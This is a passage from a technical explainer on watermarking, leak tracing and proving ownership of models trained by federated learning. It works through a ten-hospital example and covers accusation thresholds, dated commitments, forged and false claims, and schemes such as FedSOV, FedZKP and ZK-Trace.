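| TraMark | Answers from the model | No, it keeps part of each participant's update | No |
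| EmbTracker | Answers from the model | Yes | No |
| BlackCATT | Answers from the model | In principle, since it needs only the average change and the copies it made itself | No |

TraMark, as published, therefore can't be used with masks that reveal only the sum. Homomorphic encryption rules out every method except FedCIP, which still works because the participants embed the marks, but the firm then has to rely on them to do it.

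### Setting an accusation threshold

FedTracker and TraMark both name the participant whose mark best matches the suspect model. Some participant will always match best, even if the model has nothing to do with the federation. Xu and colleagues put the chance that TraMark links an unmarked model to a given participant at one divided by the number of classes the model can choose from, which is 0.5% for 200 classes and 10% for ten. The firm therefore needs a minimum match score for accusing a hospital.

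When the marks are bits stored in the model's parameters, the firm can calculate this minimum with the same binomial formula as for an ownership watermark. The chance that an unrelated model would match at least 96 of a particular hospital's 128 bits is about six in a billion, and the chance that it would do so for any of the ten hospitals is about one in 16 million. This calculation doesn't cover the risk of blaming an innocent hospital when another one leaked the model, because every copy contains traces of old marks. The firm has to measure that risk by checking each hospital's copy against the other nine marks.

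For Tardos codes, let $\varepsilon$ be the highest acceptable probability of accusing a given innocent participant, $t$ the number of triggers, and $\tau$ the lowest probability the owner allows for any answer. The threshold is

$$Z = \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{1}{3\sqrt{\tau}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{9\tau} + \frac{2t}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, $\tau = 0.01$ and 250 triggers, the threshold $Z$ is about 141. An innocent participant's score averages zero with a standard deviation of about 16. The threshold is set far above that range because one lucky match on an answer with probability 0.01 adds almost 10 to the score. If every answer had probability 0.1 and the threshold were calculated for the triggers used so far, a sole leaker who always matched would pass it after 34 triggers, and a colluder who matched half the time would need about 85.

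The firm should account for every test it runs, since each is another chance to make a mistake. Testing ten hospitals multiplies the risk by up to ten. Checking the scores after each of 250 triggers, and stopping as soon as someone passes, could multiply it by up to another 250, raising the combined risk from one in a million to as much as 0.25%. The firm can avoid most of this increase by fixing the number of triggers in advance. If it tries several versions of the trigger images, it should lower $\varepsilon$ to compensate.

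The formula also assumes that the triggers don't naturally suggest particular answers, but BlackCATT adjusts its images to make the assigned answers easier to learn. To check the effect, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 10%. They accused an innocent participant in at most 4.2% of real leaks, and somebody in 8.4% of tests on 250 unrelated models, both within the limit. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, they saw no false accusations in their main experiments, but 250 models are far too few to confirm such a small probability. When they made the answer probabilities more even, they did falsely accuse some participants, mostly after colluders had heavily pruned and retrained the model.

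Before round 1, the firm can simulate the federation and average every pair (45) and every group of three (120) of the ten copies. It should then fine-tune and prune the averaged models, and raise the detection threshold until it no longer flags any innocent hospital. If that threshold misses too many colluders, the firm should add triggers or lengthen the marks rather than lower the threshold.

The rule should also allow for more than one guilty hospital. EmbTracker flags a participant only if its trigger word works at least 90% of the time and no other participant's does, so it would flag no one if two colluders' marks both survived. The firm should treat two scores at or above the threshold as possible evidence of collusion. If no hospital reaches the threshold, the firm shouldn't accuse the one with the highest score, but it can still use the ownership watermark to pursue the competitor.

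## Proving a claim against a suspect model

If a competitor's product passes the firm's threshold for a match, the firm then has to convince a court, or an expert whom both sides accept. The competitor will ask when the firm chose its test and whether an honest rival's model could also match. Any hospital that the firm accuses will ask who else had the hospital's copy of the model.

### What a match can support

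A match may support four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Main evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The two models have a common origin | Matching triggers, bits or parameters | Both may come from the same public model, or the test may flag unrelated models |
| The firm owns the model | Contracts, training records, a dated registration of the mark | The claimant may have found or added its mark later |
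| A particular hospital leaked it | A tracing mark and delivery records | An intruder may have stolen the copy, or the aggregator may have made another one |
| Someone broke the law or a contract | The agreement, and what each party did and knew | A licence may have allowed the use |

Common origin alone doesn't show who copied whom, so the competitor could reply that the firm stole the model from it.

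### Collecting evidence in order

The firm should collect evidence before it accuses anyone, because the operator of an online service can replace the model overnight.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** An independent expert opens an ordinary customer account and records every input, answer, time and product version. If the firm has lawfully obtained the model file, the expert calculates its hash and works on a copy.
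2. **Run the registered black-box test.** The firm has already fixed the triggers, the expected answers and the threshold. The expert mixes the triggers with ordinary scans, so that the operator is less likely to notice them.
3. **Seek white-box access.** The firm uses the result to ask a court to have the competitor give its file to a neutral expert. The expert reads the hidden bits and compares the parameters directly. Close agreement in every layer is strong evidence of copying, unless both models started from the same public one.
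4. **Trace the copy.** The expert compares the file's hash with the hashes in the delivery log. An exact match identifies the copy at once, but changing a single parameter changes the hash. If no hash matches, the expert reads the tracing marks.
5. **Let someone else repeat the test.** The verifier receives the registered test, the firm's own model, the software and all the raw answers, including those from unrelated models and from tests that found nothing.

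### Marks forged after the fact

Anyone who has a model can find a "watermark" in it that nobody embedded. In the earlier example, a layer had the parameters 1.0, 0.9 and 1.5, and the firm's secret lists gave the bits 1 and 0. A competitor who wants to read 0 and 1 from the same parameters can choose different lists:

- (1, −3, 1) gives 1.0 − 2.7 + 1.5 = −0.2, which means 0.
- (2, −1, 0) gives 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1, which means 1.

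With enough lists, the competitor could read its company name from the model without changing a parameter. *FedSOV* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) proves that this works against FedIPR's hidden bits, because each bit has infinitely many suitable lists. A thief can also train its own real mark into a stolen model, which then contains both parties' marks.

### A dated commitment

The firm can protect itself by fixing its evidence before anyone could have forged it. It puts the mark and the test in a file, adds a long random number $r$, and calculates

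$$C = H(r \,\|\, \text{owner} \,\|\, \text{model} \,\|\, \text{lists and bits} \,\|\, \text{triggers and answers} \,\|\, \text{thresholds})$$

The symbol $\|$ means that one item follows another, and $H$ is a hash function, like the one used to measure a TEE's startup code. The firm has a notary or timestamping service record the date of the commitment $C$. Nobody can work out the mark from $C$, and the random number stops people from testing guesses. In a dispute, the firm shows the file to the verifier, who recalculates the hash. If the firm had altered one trigger, the hash would not match $C$.

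The competitor can't backdate its forged lists, because it chose them to fit parameters that didn't exist until the firm had trained the model. The firm should register a commitment to the ownership mark before round 1 and to each set of tracing marks before delivery. Each commitment is small, so registering one in each of 50 rounds is easy.

A commitment proves that the test existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the test is fair.

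### FedRight and the model's own behaviour

An owner who embedded no mark can still look for unusual behaviour that a copy would share, which many papers call a model's fingerprint. FedRight, by Chen, Li and colleagues, generates adversarial inputs from the owner's model and trains a detector to recognise how that model and its copies respond to them. The firm could alter a healthy scan slightly until its own model classified it as pneumonia. A copy would probably make the same mistake, but an unrelated model might not.

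This doesn't affect accuracy, and it works for models that the firm sent out before it considered watermarks. However, it can't trace a leak if all ten hospitals have the same model. It also requires inputs that fool copies but not unrelated models, and adversarial inputs often fool both.

### Dishonest tests and innocent models

A dishonest accuser can exploit this by choosing inputs that fool as many models as possible. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested such an attack under deliberately difficult conditions. The accuser had to date its commitment before the suspect model existed and knew nothing about that model, but had similar training data.

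The accuser trained its own model and several helper models, then altered 100 images until all of these models gave wrong answers on them. It registered these images as its trigger set. The table shows how often innocent models gave the registered answers, even though their design and training data differed from the accuser's. The thresholds are the strictest Liu and colleagues considered, based on the lowest match rate among models they had actually copied.

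| Innocent model | Matches | Threshold for a trigger watermark | Threshold for a fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 94.3% | 48% | 87% |
| ImageNet classifier, ten classes | 72.6% | 32% | 46% |
| Amazon's Rekognition service | 68.4% | 59% | 36% |

The false claims succeeded in all these cases. They also succeeded against the other four schemes tested when the threshold was the average for copied and independent models. Preparing the images took under 20 minutes on one graphics card, not counting the time to train the helper models. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar results for three fingerprinting methods. Its attack made independent models look about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer.

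Training the suspect model to resist adversarial inputs cut the match rate on CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 32.5%, but lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. A better defence is for the verifier to train several models independently, run the accuser's test on them, and reject the test if they all look stolen. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser with repeated access to these models could design triggers to get around the check, so the verifier should limit the number of attempts.

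The firm can make its test harder to challenge by committing to the trigger images before taking their labels from a public source of random numbers. It can't have designed the images to produce those labels, because nobody knew the labels yet. It should record every draw, because otherwise it could repeat the process until it got convenient labels.

A similar trick works with hidden bits. The scale parameters of normalisation layers are usually positive, so a list of positive numbers will give 1 for almost any network, and a list of negative numbers will give 0. A dishonest accuser could register such lists years in advance and then claim to find its mark in almost any network. This is another reason to choose the bits at random, independently of the lists.

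A test can also wrongly identify an independently trained model as stolen, even when nobody is cheating. Liu and colleagues studied one scheme, dataset inference, which checks for signs that a suspect model learned from the owner's training data. On CIFAR-10, an independently trained model scored as high as 90%, while a model they had copied scored only 72.8%. Two firms that train on similar scans, or start from the same public network, could also end up with models that behave alike, so the unrelated models used as controls should include some trained on similar data.

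### FedSOV's signatures

FedSOV ties the hidden bits to signature keys. Each participant creates a private key for signing messages and a public key that lets anyone check its signatures. The server joins the $K$ public keys together, and their hash becomes the mark that every participant embeds:

$$h = H(pk_1 \,\|\, pk_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, pk_K)$$

To make a claim, a participant gives the verifier the list of public keys. The verifier checks that the hash of these keys is close enough to the bits in the suspect model, then sends the participant a new random message to sign. Nobody can reuse a copied signature, because the message is different each time. A claimant also can't choose convenient bits, because nobody can control the hash's output.

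A claim based on a 2,048-bit mark requires at least 82.1% of the bits to match. A much lower threshold would be enough to rule out a chance match, but the threshold is higher because a thief can cheat in two steps. The thief can change about 365 of the marked bits in the model to match the hash of their own key, then rely on the verifier to tolerate another 365 errors. The thief therefore needs a key whose hash differs from the original mark in at most about 730 places, and the chance that a given key has such a hash is below $2^{-128}$.

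A valid signature shows that the claimant holds a key listed in the mark, but doesn't by itself prove ownership. FedSOV treats the participants as owners and gives the server no claim, because the server contributes no data. The scan-reading firm's situation is the reverse, so it should include only its own key in the mark. If it followed the published design, all ten hospitals could sign valid claims to its product.

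### FedZKP's zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that someone knows a secret without revealing it. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *FedZKP*, use one in place of the signature. Each participant publishes a table of random bits, $A$, and a string of bits, $y$, where

$$y = As \oplus e$$

The symbol $\oplus$ denotes bit addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. Each participant keeps its $s$ and $e$ secret, and $e$ contains a fixed number of ones. The hash of all participants' $A$ and $y$ becomes the mark in the model. A claimant then proves, over many short rounds, that it knows $s$ and $e$.

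1. The claimant picks two random strings, $v$ and $f$, and a random way of shuffling bits, $\pi$. It sends three commitments, $C_0$ to $\pi$ and $Av \oplus f$, $C_1$ to $\pi(f)$, and $C_2$ to $\pi(f \oplus e)$.
2. The verifier randomly chooses two of the commitments, and the claimant opens them.
3. The verifier checks whether their contents fit together. Adding the contents of $C_1$ and $C_2$, for example, gives $\pi(e)$, which must contain the right number of ones. The shuffle hides their original positions. The other two pairs let the verifier check the contents against $A$ and $y$.

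Someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare for only two of the three possible pairs, so they have at most a 2/3 chance of passing each round. Their chance of passing 300 rounds is at most $(2/3)^{300}$, or about $10^{-53}$. In one test, 300 rounds took 2.2 seconds to generate and 17.9 seconds to verify.

A zero-knowledge proof is safer than showing a verifier FedIPR's secret lists, which a dishonest verifier could reuse. Its advantage over FedSOV is smaller, because FedSOV's signature doesn't reveal the private key either. The record of an interactive zero-knowledge proof wouldn't convince an outsider, because the verifier could have made it up without the claimant. That helps a claimant who wants privacy, but a court may prefer a signature that anyone can check later.

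Before training, FedZKP also has each participant check that the server's list contains the participant's own $A$ and $y$ and has exactly $K$ entries, so the server can't add itself as an owner.

FedSOV and FedZKP both need white-box access, and both make the mark's location and lists public, which a thief can use to attack the mark. Yang and colleagues added noise to the marked parameters of a ResNet-18 with a 2,048-bit mark. By the time the mark fell below the limit, accuracy had dropped from 94.1% to 78.6%. A thief who used the public lists to flip chosen bits might reduce accuracy less than random noise did.

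### Merkle-Sign and repeated disputes

Proving ownership of a model once can make it harder to prove again. In *Merkle-Sign*, Li, Wang and Liew (2021) describe a spoil attack, in which someone who watches the proof learns the secret mark and how to check it, then retrains a stolen copy until the check fails. They found no existing watermark that was secure against this attack.

Merkle-Sign is a framework for federations whose participants jointly own the model. Each participant must be able to prove its own claim without exposing anyone else's, and if an attacker spoils one participant's mark, the others should be able to help restore that participant's claim. Several verifiers check the mark independently and vote on the result. This guards against a corrupt verifier, but more people see the evidence, so a firm that wants to keep its model secret may prefer one court-appointed expert.

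The firm can use a Merkle tree, a structure that commits to many items at once, to prepare for several disputes. Suppose the firm makes eight separate trigger sets. It hashes each set with its own random number, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, and registers only that hash. To use set 3 in court, it reveals that set, its random number, and three hashes: the hash of set 4, the combined hash of sets 1 and 2, and the combined hash of sets 5 to 8. The verifier can then recalculate the registered hash without seeing the other seven sets.

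This helps only if the sets differ enough that learning one doesn't help a thief remove the rest. For example, they should not all rely on the same white triangle.

### ZK-Trace and copied marks

*ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, September 2026) combines proofs like FedZKP's with tracing. In its example, an operator uses ten simulated monitoring stations to train a proprietary model that detects interference with satellite navigation. Each station has a public mark in the shared model and a private credential. Each delivered copy also carries a secret tracing mark based on a Tardos code, and a registry holds commitments to the marks.

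The public marks can't show who leaked or trained a model. Anyone can calculate a station's public mark and embed it in another model, so Karim and colleagues warn that finding the mark proves only that it is present. A claimant can confirm its identity by proving that it knows the private credential, but a guilty station can do this as easily as an innocent one. ZK-Trace therefore relies on the secret marks to trace leaks.

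For each suspect copy, a program uses the bits recovered from that copy to calculate an upper bound on the chance that any innocent station would score above the threshold. The system makes a certified accusation only if the score passes the threshold and this bound is low enough. If the score passes but the bound is not acceptable, the system treats the result as a lead to investigate. The researchers allowed a total risk of one in 1,000 per investigation, and repeated investigations would have to share a larger overall limit.

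The evaluation covered 16 trained models, ten for CIFAR-10 and six for satellite interference, with ten delivered copies of each. The system correctly traced all 160 single copies. It also identified a colluder in 712 of the 720 possible averages of two copies of the same model, and never implicated an innocent station.

These are strong results, but the calculation assumes that the leaked bits reveal nothing about innocent stations' secret marks. The stations were simulated from one set of recordings, and marking lowered each copy's accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, which the scan-reading firm might not accept. A thief can also escape by training a new model only on the original's outputs, which erased the marks. When stations tried to damage their own marks directly, 5 of 20 copies escaped detection. With twice as much computation, all 20 escaped, but with four times as much, the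 system detected tampering in every copy.

### When the aggregator frames a participant

The firm could frame hospital 7 by leaking a copy with that hospital's mark. A dated commitment would not expose this, because the mark would be the one the firm had registered. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes an honest tracer and can't distinguish a leak by the server from a leak by the recipient of the same copy.

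Signed delivery receipts have been suggested as additional evidence. A receipt with the file's hash proves that hospital 7 received that copy, but the firm may have kept a duplicate. Framing can be ruled out only if the firm is unable to make or keep the marked copies. An independent organisation could generate the secret marks, embed them, send out the copies and delete its own. A TEE at the aggregator could do the same if the hospitals could check its code. Either arrangement would also protect the firm by making it harder for an accused hospital to blame the firm's staff.

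The firm would need the hospital's access logs, backups and network records to tell an intruder from a dishonest employee. The contract should therefore require the hospital to keep these for as long as the firm might bring a claim.

### A case from the ten-hospital federation

Suppose the firm hears rumours of a leak and tests 200 scan-reading products. It has registered 50 triggers, each with a label chosen at random from the five diagnoses, so an unrelated model should match about ten labels by chance.

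At first, the firm plans to investigate any product with at least 20 matches. For a single unrelated model, the chance of this is 0.093%, or about one in 1,070. But the chance that at least one of 200 unrelated products reaches 20 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00093)^{200} \approx 17\%$$

The firm could easily misread a match under this rule, because a match can be more likely to be false than true even though an unrelated model has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of matching. For example, if there were a one-in-ten chance that one of the 200 products was stolen, the firm should expect about 0.19 false matches and at most 0.1 true ones.

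The firm wants the risk across all 200 products to be below one in 1,000, so the risk for each product must be below one in 200,000. It raises the threshold to 25 matches, which gives a risk of about 2.1 in a million per product and one in 2,400 for all 200. It registers the new threshold and the number of products before starting the search. If it later adds products, it must count those tests too.

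One product matches 31 triggers. The chance that any of 200 unrelated products would match that many is about one in 45 million. In the same test, 20 independently trained models, including some with the same public starting point, each match between 5 and 16. The firm asks a court for access to the competitor's model file, and a neutral expert finds 61 of the 64 ownership bits, above the threshold of 56.

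The file's hash isn't in the delivery log, which suggests someone has altered the model. The expert therefore reads the tracing marks. Hospital 7's mark matches in 118 of 128 places, well above the threshold of 96, and the other nine hospitals' marks match in 55 to 74. The suspect model's parameters are closest to those of the copy that hospital 7 received in round 41.

The evidence that the two models share an origin is now very strong. The firm's contracts, training records and dated commitment support its claim to own the model, and the competitor has no earlier record of its own. The tracing mark points to hospital 7's copy, but the hospital's logs show that an outside contractor's account downloaded the training folder one Sunday. The hospital also points out that the firm marked the copies itself and could have kept a duplicate.

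The firm therefore has a better case against the competitor than against the hospital, though it still has to show what the competitor knew, or should have known, about where the model came from. The firm may be able to prove only that the hospital failed to secure its copy, which supports a claim only if the contract required the hospital to secure it.
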